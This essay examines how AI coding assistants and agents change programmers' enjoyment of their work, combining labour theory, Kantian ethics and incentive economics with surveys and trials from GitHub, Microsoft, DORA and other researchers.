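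Historians doubt the story. Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, checked the primary sources and concluded that it was wrong. Schmidt's real name was Henry Noll. According to ExplorePAHistory, a website on Pennsylvania history, an associate of Taylor's later tracked Noll down and found a pliant doctor to pronounce him healthy, for which Taylor paid $50. Managers could separate planning from doing whether or not Noll ever loaded 47½ tons, and many did. But without the story, Taylor loses his best-known evidence that workers also gained from this separation.

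### Braverman, Kraft and deskilling

Harry Braverman, a Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that Taylor had only put into words what capitalist employers were already trying to do. He thought employers split up skilled jobs partly to save on wages. If an expert earns $80 an hour and spends 40 hours on a job, of which only ten need her skill, the employer pays $3,200. Giving the other 30 hours to someone who earns $30 an hour reduces the total to $1,700. Splitting the job also gives managers more control, because once they hold the knowledge that used to belong to the craft, they can replace any one worker more easily, and workers lose bargaining power. Braverman expected employers to keep removing skill from jobs for both reasons, in offices as well as factories. Later writers called this the deskilling thesis.

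Three years later the sociologist Philip Kraft applied it to programming in *Programmers and Managers*. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Kraft and Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, each interviewed programmers and their managers and came to similar conclusions. Kraft thought managers had adopted the main technical advances of the time to make programmers' work routine. Structured programming limits programmers to a few standard patterns, so one person's code looks much like another's. Dividing a program into modules means that nobody needs to understand the whole of it, and ready-made "canned" programs leave less to write. Kraft thought the aim was "making more of a product with fewer skilled, and therefore fewer expensive, workers".

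That quotation comes from *A book review* by Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist who had done much to promote structured programming. He wanted programmers to be able to reason about their programs and be sure they were correct, which takes skill. Kraft could answer that a technique invented for one purpose may appeal to managers for another. But he said he had become a partisan on the programmers' side, and interviews are weak evidence of why a whole industry changed. Skilled programmers also didn't disappear. In *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, Ensmenger describes a long conflict between programmers' craft habits and managers who wanted to run their work scientifically. In the 1990s, advocates of an industrial approach were still complaining that people wrote most code by hand, like artisans.

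According to Cohen's *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, critics mainly charged that Braverman ignored how workers resist. Others pointed out that employers have more than one way to manage. Andrew Friedman observed that they often get more from skilled staff by leaving them alone. Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in a Chicago engine factory, found that the men made a game of beating their piece-rate quotas. The game made the shift pass faster and got the company its output. Braverman deliberately left workers' feelings out of his book, so it is little help in judging how much they minded losing skill.

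Some critics attack a cruder theory than Braverman's. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he rejected the idea that capitalism simply forces workers into ever more menial jobs. New kinds of work keep appearing, and some require skill.

Under Taylor's system at Bethlehem, managers planned the work and Schmidt did the lifting, whereas a coding agent writes the code and Daniel decides what to ask for. The change doesn't feel like a promotion to Daniel, though it looks like one, because he did most of his thinking while writing code. His position would be closer to Schmidt's if his manager also told him what to ask the agent for and how long to spend checking the answer.

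### Kant's formula and the output target

Ruskin complained that an employer who insists on perfect work uses the workman as a tool. Immanuel Kant had already given this kind of complaint its most famous form in 1785. His formula of humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because waiters and customers, for example, use each other to get tips and food, and usually neither wrongs the other.

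Suppose Daniel's manager raises his target from eight features a month to twelve, which he can reach only if the agent writes nearly all the code. She is using him, since she intends his work to bring about something she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* sets out several tests for whether one person is using another merely as a means. Philosophers have based these tests on Kant's remarks about a man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it. Kant says that the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment and so cannot share the borrower's end.

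One test is whether Daniel could consent. In Onora O'Neill's version, he can consent only if he could prevent the treatment by refusing it, which deception and coercion both make impossible. The manager passes if she says openly that she wants more features to sell and lets people who object keep the old target. She fails if she tells the team that the agent will free up time for quality while planning to raise the target once everyone has learned to use it, because Daniel can't refuse a plan he doesn't know about.

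The test is harder to apply if she threatens to dismiss Daniel. On one view, coercion means threatening to make someone worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other, as a mugger does. Dismissal may leave Daniel roughly where he would have been had he never worked for her, unless he has moved house for the job or spent ten years learning a system that nobody else uses.

Pauline Kleingeld proposes a stricter test: the manager must, as a matter of moral principle, make her use of Daniel conditional on his actual consent. A manager who would have imposed the target without his consent fails this test even if he agrees. But the test also seems to rule out trying an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient when nothing else could save him.

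Another test is whether Daniel could share the end his manager is pursuing. The relevant end is her immediate one, more features each month, not the bonus she may hope to earn by it. On one reading, he cannot share her end if achieving it would defeat another end that he is pursuing and would not give up. Ruth can share it easily. Daniel can too if he cares about the customers and is willing to lose some pleasure for their sake. But if he is determined to keep writing code by hand, he can't share it, and his manager would then be treating him merely as a means.

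That seems too strict. Two tennis players who both want to win a championship cannot share each other's end, and they do nothing wrong by playing fairly. Employers and workers also want incompatible things whenever they negotiate pay. The test is more convincing when the manager's end goes directly against the worker's interests, as when she has Daniel write down everything he knows so that she can dismiss him.

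An employer will reply that Daniel agreed to all this, since he signed a contract, knew that the company wanted his work in order to make money, and can resign. This is often a good reply, but it depends on what he agreed to. Pascoe (2024), in *A Kantian Theory of Employment*, explains that for Kant a hired worker stayed free because he promised only a specified job for a limited time. A household servant agreed to do whatever was permissible for the good of the household, which gave the master much more authority. Pascoe thinks that modern employment is closer to the servant's position. If Daniel's contract says "software development and other duties as required", it hardly proves that he accepted this particular change, though the longer he stays, the harder it is for him to say that he hasn't accepted it.

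Agreement may also not be enough. Nancy Davis describes a case in which a rich man offers to pay for good schools for a poor mother's children if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and accepts it, yet many people think he still treats her merely as a means, because he takes unfair advantage of her need. No software company's target is nearly as bad, but the case suggests that an employee's consent counts for less when refusing would be disastrous.

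Melissa Fahmy argues in *Never Merely as a Means* (2023) that using someone merely as a means is using them in a way that violates a duty owed to them. On this view, the argument about the target is about what employers owe their staff. They may owe Daniel some protection for his craft if craft is part of a good life, but if it is only a preference, they may owe him honesty, fair pay and notice.

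Passing these tests is not enough, since Kant also requires people to treat each other as ends. Derek Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool but pays for his coffee. Parfit thinks the gangster does nothing wrong in buying it, although his attitude is terrible. A manager who sets the target openly and pays fairly, but never thinks about how the target affects Daniel, is a little like him. Setting the target does not in itself treat Daniel merely as a means, but she might be treating him that way if she lied about it or relied on his having nowhere else to go.

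### Rewarding what can be measured

Even a manager who cares only about profit has reason to be careful with targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could measure output and workers would respond to a bonus. Their answer, applied to programming, goes like this:

1. A programmer divides his attention between shipping features, which his employer can count, and keeping the code sound, which she can't measure.
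2. Up to a point he likes working, so he will put in some effort without a bonus.
3. On a fixed wage he does not mind how he divides that effort, so he will divide it as his employer asks.
4. If she pays him per feature, an hour spent on features earns him money and an hour spent on quality earns nothing. He moves all his effort to features.
5. If features are worthless without some quality, she does better to pay a fixed wage.

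Suppose he will happily work 40 hours a week, and a week's code is worth $10 × hours on features × hours on quality. If he spends 20 hours on each, the code is worth $4,000. A bonus might persuade him to work 50 hours, but he would spend them all on features and the code would be worth nothing.

Real programmers rarely abandon quality altogether, because they care about it or because colleagues check their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also have a formula for less extreme cases. Leaving aside the risk that an uncertain bonus puts on the worker, it comes to:

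best bonus = value of an extra hour on features − value of an extra hour on quality × hours of quality lost for each extra hour on features

An employer might value an hour on features at $100 and an hour on quality at $150. If each extra hour on features takes half an hour from quality, the best bonus for features is 100 − 150 × 0.5 = $25 an hour. If it takes 0.8 hours, the result is −$20, and the employer should not reward features at all. The bonus should be smaller if the count of features is unreliable and the worker dislikes uncertain pay, but larger if working on features also makes quality easier to improve.

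A target with no money attached can have the same effect if promotions or dismissals depend on it. AI can also strengthen the incentive from an existing bonus, even if the bonus stays the same. If a programmer gets a $50 bonus for each feature and a feature takes ten hours, he earns $5 in bonuses for each hour he spends on features. If an AI agent cuts the time to two hours, he earns $25 an hour, so he gains five times as much from each hour he takes away from other work.

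Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from other industries that fits the model. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents where they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food chains typically gave the managers of their own restaurants no explicit bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees kept at least 90% of sales. These patterns may have other causes, but the prediction about shifting effort is plausible. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina who wanted a better performance rating was caught giving her students the answers to a state test.

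Daniel's enjoyment matters in the model because it makes him willing to work without a bonus. If he likes making code clear and reliable, his employer gets some quality that she neither measures nor pays for separately. Under a strong target, he gives up more by doing that work. But in the model she has no reason to protect enjoyment that doesn't improve the product or help her hire and keep staff. For example, if Daniel loves writing a sorting routine that the agent would write equally well, she loses nothing when he stops.

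Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest grouping tasks into jobs by how easily an employer can measure them. One person would do the measurable tasks for a bonus, and another would do the rest for a fixed wage. Ruth might ship features while Daniel looks after the parts of the system where mistakes are serious and hard to detect. Both would probably like that, but each would see less of the work through from beginning to end, which Hackman and Oldham thought made a job less meaningful.

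### Accepting lower pay for craft

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that a free market can give people meaningful work if they want it enough. If meaningful jobs raise productivity, firms seeking profit will create them. If productivity stays the same, firms will create them to attract workers. If meaningful work is less efficient, somebody has to bear the cost. Workers can accept lower wages, as university teachers do when they could earn more in industry, or customers can pay higher prices. If neither group thinks it worth the money, one remaining option is to ban the less meaningful jobs, but Nozick asked what right a government would have to impose its view on workers who prefer the pay.

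Nozick also doubted claims like Smith's that dull work makes people dull. He suggested that people with little initiative might be more willing to take dull jobs and stay in them. This was a fair objection to the evidence of the time, but a few years later Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler reported on American men they had followed for ten years and found influence in both directions. Men who thought more flexibly moved into more complex jobs, and complex jobs made men's thinking more flexible.

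The market might settle Daniel's case through pay. Suppose a faster method adds $30,000 a year to what each worker produces. Daniel's colleague Omar likes the old method but would give it up for $20,000 a year. If the company switches him to the new method and raises his pay by $25,000, he and the company each gain $5,000. Daniel would want $40,000 to switch. That is more than the new method adds, so the company can't pay him out of the gain, and he should keep the old method.

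Who pays for this depends on who has the right to choose the method. If Daniel has it, he carries on at his present salary. If the company has it, he has to offer to take a pay cut of more than $30,000. A cut of $35,000 would leave both him and the company $5,000 better off than if he used the new method at full pay. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient arrangement regardless of who starts with the right.

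But Daniel has a mortgage. He might turn down $40,000 to give up the old method, yet be unable to pay more than $15,000 to keep it. His craft then has no single dollar value to him, and he keeps it only if he, rather than his employer, has the right to choose.

The bargain can also fail because one side is much stronger. Suppose changing jobs would cost Omar the equivalent of $25,000 a year. The company can then impose the new method without a raise, since he loses less by staying. The change still produces more than it costs him, but he gets none of the benefit. If leaving would cost Daniel $45,000, the company can do the same to him, and his loss of $40,000 is then greater than the company's gain. He could offer to take a pay cut to keep the old method, if he could afford one, but his manager may not want two methods and two pay scales in one team, and may read the offer as a sign that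 he isn't committed to the job.

But if competitors adopt the faster method and cut their prices, the $30,000 may go to customers, leaving the company with nothing to compensate Omar. A company that keeps the old method has to charge the same lower prices, so Daniel would have to take a real pay cut to keep working as he always has. Replacing the owners would not remove this pressure. Nozick pointed out that worker-owned firms would also have to match their rivals, accept lower incomes or persuade customers to pay more.

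Or there may be no such job to take. NYU lecture notes on Nozick object that the most dispiriting jobs often have the lowest wages, and that people with families to support may be unable to take a pay cut. A comment on Arneson's work from the University of Wisconsin's *Interrogations for Equality Seminar* adds that people may choose assembly-line work only because their options are unfairly limited. Both objections apply less to programmers than to most workers, because many programmers earn enough to accept a pay cut. But programmers share code, so if everyone else on the team uses agents, Daniel will spend much of his day reading what the agents wrote, even if he is allowed to write his own part by hand. He needs a whole team that works his way, and enough customers to pay for it. He will find it harder than a cabinetmaker would to charge extra for handwork, because people who buy a hand-made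 table can see and enjoy the handwork, but people who use an app cannot tell who wrote its code.

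## First reports that AI made programmers happier, 2021 to 2024

With the first AI coding tools, Daniel would have kept most of the work he enjoyed. In 2021 Microsoft's GitHub began a free preview of Copilot, which then only completed code. Users could accept, change or ignore its suggestions, and in early 2022 they accepted only about 27% of those they saw. Most early evidence about AI and programmers' happiness concerns tools of this kind, which did far less than today's coding agents.

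Many programmers also hoped that AI would take over their least favourite tasks. *Toward Effective AI Support for Developers* describes an April 2023 survey in which 737 Microsoft developers each chose up to three tasks they most wanted AI to help with. Writing tests was chosen by 44% and writing documentation by 37%, but only 25% chose writing or reorganising code. Respondents called testing monotonous. A tool that shortened those chores could please Daniel as much as Ruth.

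### GitHub's survey of Copilot users

The best-known early figures come from GitHub's *Research*, a blog post of September 2022 about a survey of more than 2,000 Copilot users. Between 60% and 75% agreed with each of three statements, that with Copilot they felt more fulfilled with their job, felt less frustrated when coding and could focus on more satisfying work. 73% said Copilot helped them stay in the flow, and 87% said it saved them mental effort on repetitive tasks.

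Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, give the details of what appears to be the same survey. All eight worked for GitHub. They e-mailed 17,420 people who were using the free preview and had agreed to receive messages from the company. They got 2,047 replies, about 12%, that they could match to records of each person's Copilot use in the previous few weeks.

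So the respondents had chosen to try Copilot, to hear from GitHub and to answer. Anyone who had tried the tool and given it up before those weeks would have had no records to match. This could make a large difference. For example, if 65% of the people who answered felt more fulfilled, but only 30% of those who didn't answer, the true share among everyone GitHub e-mailed would be about 34%.

Respondents rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with twelve statements that were all favourable to Copilot, such as "I feel more fulfilled with my job when using GitHub Copilot." Someone who disagreed with this one might have felt no different or might have felt worse, and the survey did not record which.

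The statement mentions the job, but it may still have measured satisfaction with the tool. Ziegler and colleagues found that answers on the different topics were strongly correlated, as would be expected if people who liked Copilot agreed with almost anything good about it. They mainly wanted to know whether usage records could predict how productive people felt. The best predictor was the share of suggestions a person accepted, but its correlation with the overall score was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. They also cite an earlier study of 25 people in which participants liked Copilot even though it had no measurable effect on how long tasks took.

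### The Dear Diary trial

A randomised trial avoids part of this problem, because the researchers decide who gets the tool. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes one conducted in the summer of 2023 at a large software company, evidently Microsoft, which employed three of the four researchers. They invited 10,000 randomly chosen engineers, and 228 eligible ones agreed to take part. Engineers who already used Copilot continued using it. The researchers randomly assigned the rest either to start using Copilot or to avoid AI coding tools for three weeks. Everyone received a short daily diary form with questions about their work, energy and productivity.

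The final sample had 106 people: 35 new users, 29 in the control group and 42 existing users. Among the new users, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 on a five-point scale, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust in the tools did not change significantly, and neither did people's answers about how they felt at work.

The two increases compare the same people before and after, without subtracting any change in the control group. On another question, new users' confidence that they had a unique set of technical skills rose from 4.22 to 4.46, but the control group's rose from 4.23 to 4.46 without Copilot. Something else must have affected the answers in those weeks, perhaps the constant news about AI. Still, the rise in liking was nearly four times as large, so much of it probably came from using the tool.

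The diaries help explain why people could like Copilot without trusting it more. One engineer was shocked at how well it wrote documentation and promised to "happily write docs like this forever". Another was thrilled when a whole function appeared, then found that many of the names in it were slightly wrong, and that these errors were harder to spot than they would have been while typing.

In the closing survey, the researchers asked how AI tools had affected how people felt about their work and workplace. Of 88 answers, 38% reported no change. The most common change was feeling more satisfied or feeling good, followed by being less bored. Others felt they had to learn new skills to avoid being left behind, or expected companies to need fewer programmers. But the 88 answers cannot all have come from the 35 new users, so they don't show the effect of getting Copilot alone.

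The trial also lost some of the benefit of randomisation. About a quarter of the control group tried AI tools anyway, and about a quarter of the people assigned to Copilot never used it. Butler and colleagues left both groups out of the final sample, so the results excluded any engineer who got Copilot and decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Those engineers might have been unhappy with it.

Company records showed no statistically significant effect on how much code people changed, how many changes they submitted for review or how long they spent programming. This is weak evidence that Copilot made no difference, because the trial had, by the researchers' calculation, only about a 6% chance of detecting an effect on the amount of code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three much larger company trials and found that programmers with a code-completion tool finished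 26% more tasks.

### More satisfaction but less valued work

DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organisations make software, asked more directly about the job in a survey for its 2024 report. Nearly 3,000 people answered, of whom about 29% were developers and 23% were managers. DORA asked them how they felt about their job overall, how much focus they achieved (which it called flow), and what percentage of their time they spent on work they considered valuable.

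DORA (2024) then estimated how the answers would change if a person increased their reliance on AI by 25%:

- flow would rise by 2.6%;
- job satisfaction would rise by 2.2%;
- productivity, as people judged it themselves, would rise by 2.1%;
- time on repetitive manual work with little lasting value would rise by 0.4%;
- burnout would fall by 0.6%;
- time on valuable work would fall by 2.6%.

DORA treated the changes in repetitive work and burnout as no change. The other effects are small, and they come from comparing people at one point in time, not from an experiment. Programmers who already liked their jobs may have been more willing to try AI.

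The fall in valuable work surprised DORA's researchers, because companies had promised that AI would free people for something better. The researchers proposed a "vacuum hypothesis" to explain it. Respondents tended to value programming and dislike things like meetings, and AI helped more with programming, so it shortened the work people valued and left a gap in the week. Suppose Daniel spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on programming he values, and AI cuts this to 16. Unless he fills the four hours saved with something else he values, his share of valuable work drops from 50% to 40%.

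DORA hypothesized that people were more satisfied because the meaning of their work comes from its effect on other people rather than from writing the code. One interviewee described the sense of achievement in building something from scratch and seeing customers use it. This may be right about Ruth, but the four hours Daniel lost were the ones he enjoyed. The hypothesis also doesn't explain where the time went. It doesn't seem to have gone to tedious tasks, since the time people spent on repetitive work hardly changed.

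DORA followed up with ten interviews of about 90 minutes each. Storer (2024), in *How gen AI affects the value of development work*, sorted the answers into five kinds of value: the work's effect on the world, recognition, pay, the inherent worth of doing it, and enjoyment. Storer thought AI would probably increase the work's effect on the world by speeding it up, but could reduce enjoyment if it took over a task that someone liked, and suggested letting people do those tasks without AI. Storer knew of no company that made AI compulsory, and so thought people could keep doing whatever they enjoyed for the time being. By 2025, however, DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025) included a question on how far respondents felt that using AI at work was mandatory.

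### What DORA found a year later

The finding on valuable work reversed in DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). People who had adopted AI more fully reported spending a larger share of their time on valuable work than otherwise similar people who had adopted it less. Their burnout was about the same. The main comparison covered ten outcomes but left out job satisfaction and flow, which had risen in the 2024 results.

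The reversal may have happened because programmers had learned to use AI on the right tasks. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, said AI might have been handling some of the grunt work. But Harvey also told TechTarget that DORA had measured the outcomes differently from the year before, so the change in method may explain part of the reversal.

The new measure of AI adoption also makes the result harder to apply to Daniel. It combined how much people relied on AI, how often they turned to it with a problem, and how much they trusted its output. Someone who used AI all day because the team expected it, but distrusted the output, would count as a weaker adopter than an enthusiast who used it just as often. Enthusiasts may be more inclined to think their time is well spent.

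DORA also found that AI users reported more "authentic pride" but no more meaning in their work, according to ADTmag's *What 2025 DORA Report Means for Developers* (2025). The pride questions included how accomplished, productive and successful people generally felt. The meaning questions included whether they had found a meaningful career and whether their work helped them understand themselves. A tool that helps people finish more could easily raise pride scores without affecting meaning scores.

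Even in 2025, 61% of DORA's respondents said they never let AI work in the background as an agent, so these results still mostly concern people who worked alongside the tool. DORA's May 2026 report covers companies' return on AI spending. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a DevOps Paradox podcast episode about that report, mentions a dip in productivity in the first one to three months, before output climbs. If the same happens with code completion, the Dear Diary trial took place entirely within the dip.

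### Experiments on the next task

Someone can enjoy working with AI and then find other work duller. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues tested this in four experiments with about 3,500 people, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Participants did tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an e-mail or a performance review for a subordinate (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Some did the first task with ChatGPT and the second without it, while others did both without help.

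People did better work with ChatGPT, but the improvement did not carry over to the second task, which they did alone. After the switch, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20% on average. An 11% fall would take a motivation rating of 5 on a seven-point scale to about 4.5, which is a modest change, though it followed a single short task.

Wu and colleagues think AI weakens people's connection to a task because they no longer feel fully in charge of the result. Having ChatGPT write the performance review removed the thinking and personal touches that made the job engaging. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of writers, lends this some support. It found that giving people a passive role in the early creative stages could make them less satisfied and their work worse.

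But the drop appeared after people had lost the tool, so it might be a reaction to losing it. Writing an e-mail unaided may feel tedious to someone who has just watched a chatbot write one in seconds. Deci's paid students likewise lost interest in their puzzle once the payments stopped. If so, AI makes unaided work less appealing by comparison but doesn't make assisted work any worse. Daniel might notice this on days when he writes code by hand.

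What employers should do depends on which explanation is right. Wu and colleagues suggest alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it, which makes sense if people need regular practice at being in charge. But if the problem is the contrast, alternating would expose people to it repeatedly. The participants were also writing short texts that had no bearing on their own careers, and a programmer who has spent years learning to code might react more strongly or hardly at all.

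### The withdrawn figure of 82%

A much gloomier result circulated widely in late 2024. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described 1,018 scientists at a company that develops new materials. Supposedly, scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, but 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work, mainly because they used less of their creativity and skill. This seemed to confirm what Daniel feared. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper.

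On 16 May 2025, after a confidential internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It said the author was no longer at MIT, and asked the website hosting the paper and the journal considering it to withdraw the paper.

GitHub's survey had a biased sample, but it still records the answers of some 2,000 real users. By contrast, nobody can say with confidence that the answers behind the 82% figure came from real scientists. Neither the figure nor its withdrawal is therefore evidence of how AI affects scientists' happiness.

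### Enjoyment of a task and enjoyment of a job

The early studies are good evidence that many programmers who tried code completion liked it, often because it relieved them of dull work. They are weaker evidence that it made programmers happier with their jobs as a whole, because programmers spend much of their time on things other than coding. Butler and colleagues cite one study in which developers spent 18% of their time coding on a good day and 11% on a bad one, and another in which coding took up 21% of their time.

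Suppose coding fills a fifth of Ruth's week and a tool makes it one point more enjoyable on a five-point scale. If nothing else changes, her average enjoyment across the week rises by only 0.2 points, which a trial with 35 new users would probably miss. But people don't judge a job by averaging their hours. If coding is the part of the week Ruth looks forward to, it could account for far more than a fifth of how she feels about her job.

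Averages can also hide losses. If 60 programmers in a team of 100 become half a point more satisfied and the other 40 become half a point less satisfied, the average rises by 0.1, which a report would describe as a small improvement. None of the results above separates programmers who enjoy writing code from those who mainly want the finished product. DORA's 2025 questionnaire came closest, with a question about whether people enjoyed coming up with new solutions to problems, but its main results were averages.

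A better test would resemble the study of bank clerks by Hackman and colleagues, with a control group added. Researchers would record how much each person enjoyed coding at the start. They would ask everyone the same question about the job before some teams got the tool and again many months later, and would include people who stopped using it in the results. The long gap would let the novelty wear off and give managers time to respond. A three-week trial will usually end before anyone raises Daniel's target, so it can't show whether he would still like the tool with a higher one.

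## Studies of the shift from writing code to checking it, 2024 to 2026

Many programmers in 2024 knew which work they wanted to give to AI, like the Microsoft developers who wanted it to write their tests. In *Using AI-Based Coding Assistants in Practice*, Sergeyuk, Golubev and colleagues (2024) asked 481 programmers to rate five activities by how enjoyable and how easy they were, and by how likely they would be to delegate each one to an AI assistant. Building new features was the most popular activity. 86% enjoyed it, and 48% would rather do it themselves. Writing tests was the least popular, with 46% finding it unpleasant and 70% willing to delegate it. The answers about documentation and similar text were much the same. If AI took only the work people wanted to delegate, Daniel would have more time for the coding he likes.

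The pattern is much weaker among individuals. People who disliked writing documentation were somewhat more eager to delegate it (a correlation of −0.32), but those who most enjoyed building features were hardly more reluctant than others to delegate that (−0.04). Nearly everyone enjoyed building features, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The question also didn't separate enjoying the work from enjoying its result. Ruth and Daniel would both say they enjoy building new features, but Ruth enjoys having the feature and would gladly let an AI build it.

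AI was already doing some of the favourite work. Among respondents, 57% had AI generate code when they built features, nearly as many as the 61% who had it generate tests. Sergeyuk and colleagues also asked why people kept AI out of some steps. Respondents said they wanted to do the work themselves or learn from it in only 7% of the answers. More often, they wrote that they didn't need help (23%), that AI's output was inaccurate (18%), or that they didn't trust it and wanted to stay in control (16%). People probably kept the enjoyable work in 2024 partly because AI did it badly, and some of their reasons weaken as the tools improve.

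### Coding agents and the favourite work

A coding agent writes both the feature and its tests, so the division of 2024 remains only if the user holds some tasks back. Even people with simpler tools held little back. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) studied 22 developers at the software company SAP, most of whom used Copilot and ChatGPT. The developers said they most wanted AI's help with generating tests, but they used it about as much for writing code, and less for everything else.

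The best evidence on agents comes from work records, such as code changes and calendar entries. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million such records from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare what changed at firms that had just adopted it with what changed at firms that had not. Coding assistants and coding agents both made people more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it becomes part of the product. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

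For example, suppose Daniel's team can write 20 changes a week and review 25. Agents double the writing to 40, but each change now takes longer to check, so the team can review only 22. Its output rises by only 10%, from 20 to 22. To finish more, someone has to switch from writing, which now needs people least because of the agents, to reviewing.

Vella and Blincoe surveyed software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people took part both times. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant, and 2% said they spent more. Around 80% had already reported spending less time in the first survey, so most of that change came before the study began.

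The balance between making and checking code shifted during the six months. Vella and Blincoe compared each person's average answer about designing, writing and reorganising code with their average answer about reviewing, testing and debugging. The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, which is statistically reliable. The average answer about reviewing was only just above "about the same", and the answer about testing was below it, so the wider gap doesn't mean that engineers spent many more hours checking.

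Vella and Blincoe suspect that engineers do much of their checking without calling it review or testing, for example when they read a suggestion and decide whether to keep it. They propose a new category, supervisory work, which consists of directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it. Supervisory work differs from ordinary review because it includes directing, which happens before there is any output to review. One engineer, asked how work had changed, wrote: "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way."

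Vella and Blincoe quote Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial automation and described a job reduced to monitoring as "very boring but very responsible". Vella and Blincoe think supervising an AI is more active than watching a control panel, because the engineer decides what to hand over with each request and has to judge each result. That could make it a skilled job with plenty of autonomy, both of which count in a job's favour under the job characteristics model. However, they did not ask whether people found the work satisfying, and they leave that question for future studies.

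### The productivity-experience paradox

In both surveys, 84% of the engineers said AI had made them more productive. Vella and Blincoe also asked how AI affected three parts of the engineers' experience: feedback loops (how quickly and effectively they get and act on information about their work), mental effort, and flow. The share who said at least one of these had got worse rose from 14% to 27% between the surveys. The researchers call this a "productivity-experience paradox", meaning that engineers kept feeling productive while their experience of the work got worse.

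The average ratings give this only limited support. On a scale where 3 means that AI made no difference and 5 means that it made things much better, the rating for feedback loops rose from 3.73 to 3.95, which was the only reliable change. The ratings for mental effort fell from 3.74 to 3.60 and for flow from 3.54 to 3.36, but both declines could be due to chance. The average respondent still thought AI did slightly more good than harm on all three.

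The percentages work out to 13 of 94 people who rated something as worse in the first survey and 25 in the second. By the same calculation, seven people complained about flow in the first survey and 19 in the second, so the 12 additional people who felt that AI was breaking their concentration could account for the whole net increase. The average rating for flow moved less because 35% of people rated it lower than before while 27% rated it higher. This is good evidence that a growing minority had trouble with flow, but it doesn't show that engineers' experience in general was getting worse.

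Vella and Blincoe also report that changes in people's experience were unrelated to changes in how productive they felt. But 77% gave the same productivity rating both times, so there was little change to compare. In the October 2024 survey, engineers who thought AI helped their flow were also fairly likely to feel more productive (a correlation of 0.49). By April 2025 the link was much weaker (0.20), so an employer who asked only about productivity would have learned less about engineers' flow in April than in October.

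People can work faster with AI even when they concentrate less. One engineer wrote that using AI "does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process". People might disagree about whether the extra speed is worth the lost concentration.

The true decline may be larger than the surveys found, because they covered only people who were using AI at the time, and those who had grown tired of it had less reason to return for the second questionnaire. But 82% of those who returned had changed their combination of tools, so it is unclear whether flow declined because people had used AI for longer or because they were using different products.

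### Deep focus and control

Mali and colleagues ran their survey between June and September 2026, when agents were much more capable. Their 48 respondents, mostly software engineers, rated 26 statements twice, once for programming without AI and once for programming with it. A rating of 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement. These are some of the averages:

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
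|---|---|---|
| I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I have control over the code design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I switch between programming tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |
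| I write large blocks of original code from scratch | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| I repeat the same type of task many times | 3.15 | 3.23 |
| I solve problems that directly matter to users or a project | 4.31 | 4.00 |

The first five differences are statistically reliable, and the last four are not. Ratings for deep focus and control over design each fell by more than a point. With AI, 26 people rated deep focus lower, 18 rated it the same and four rated it higher.

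Mali and colleagues suggest that focus suffers because an agent may take seconds or hours on a task, while its user waits or starts something else. That fits Csikszentmihalyi's idea that flow needs quick feedback on each action. Simpler tools can also interrupt people. A programmer in the 2024 survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues described thinking several steps ahead of the code on the screen and constantly having to go back to check whether the AI had written what the programmer meant.

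The fall in control may matter more for the job as a whole, since autonomy is central to both the job characteristics model and self-determination theory. But the statement covers control over the code's design, and a programmer could lose some of that while keeping full control over when and how to work.

Talking less to colleagues affects what Gheaus and Herzog call community. The SAP developers agreed that they turned to AI for feedback sooner than to their teammates, though beforehand they had tended to find teammates' feedback more helpful. One engineer in Vella and Blincoe's study had much less trust that colleagues who used AI heavily knew what their own code was doing. If that view spreads, programmers may also get less recognition for good work, because their colleagues will not know how much of it is theirs.

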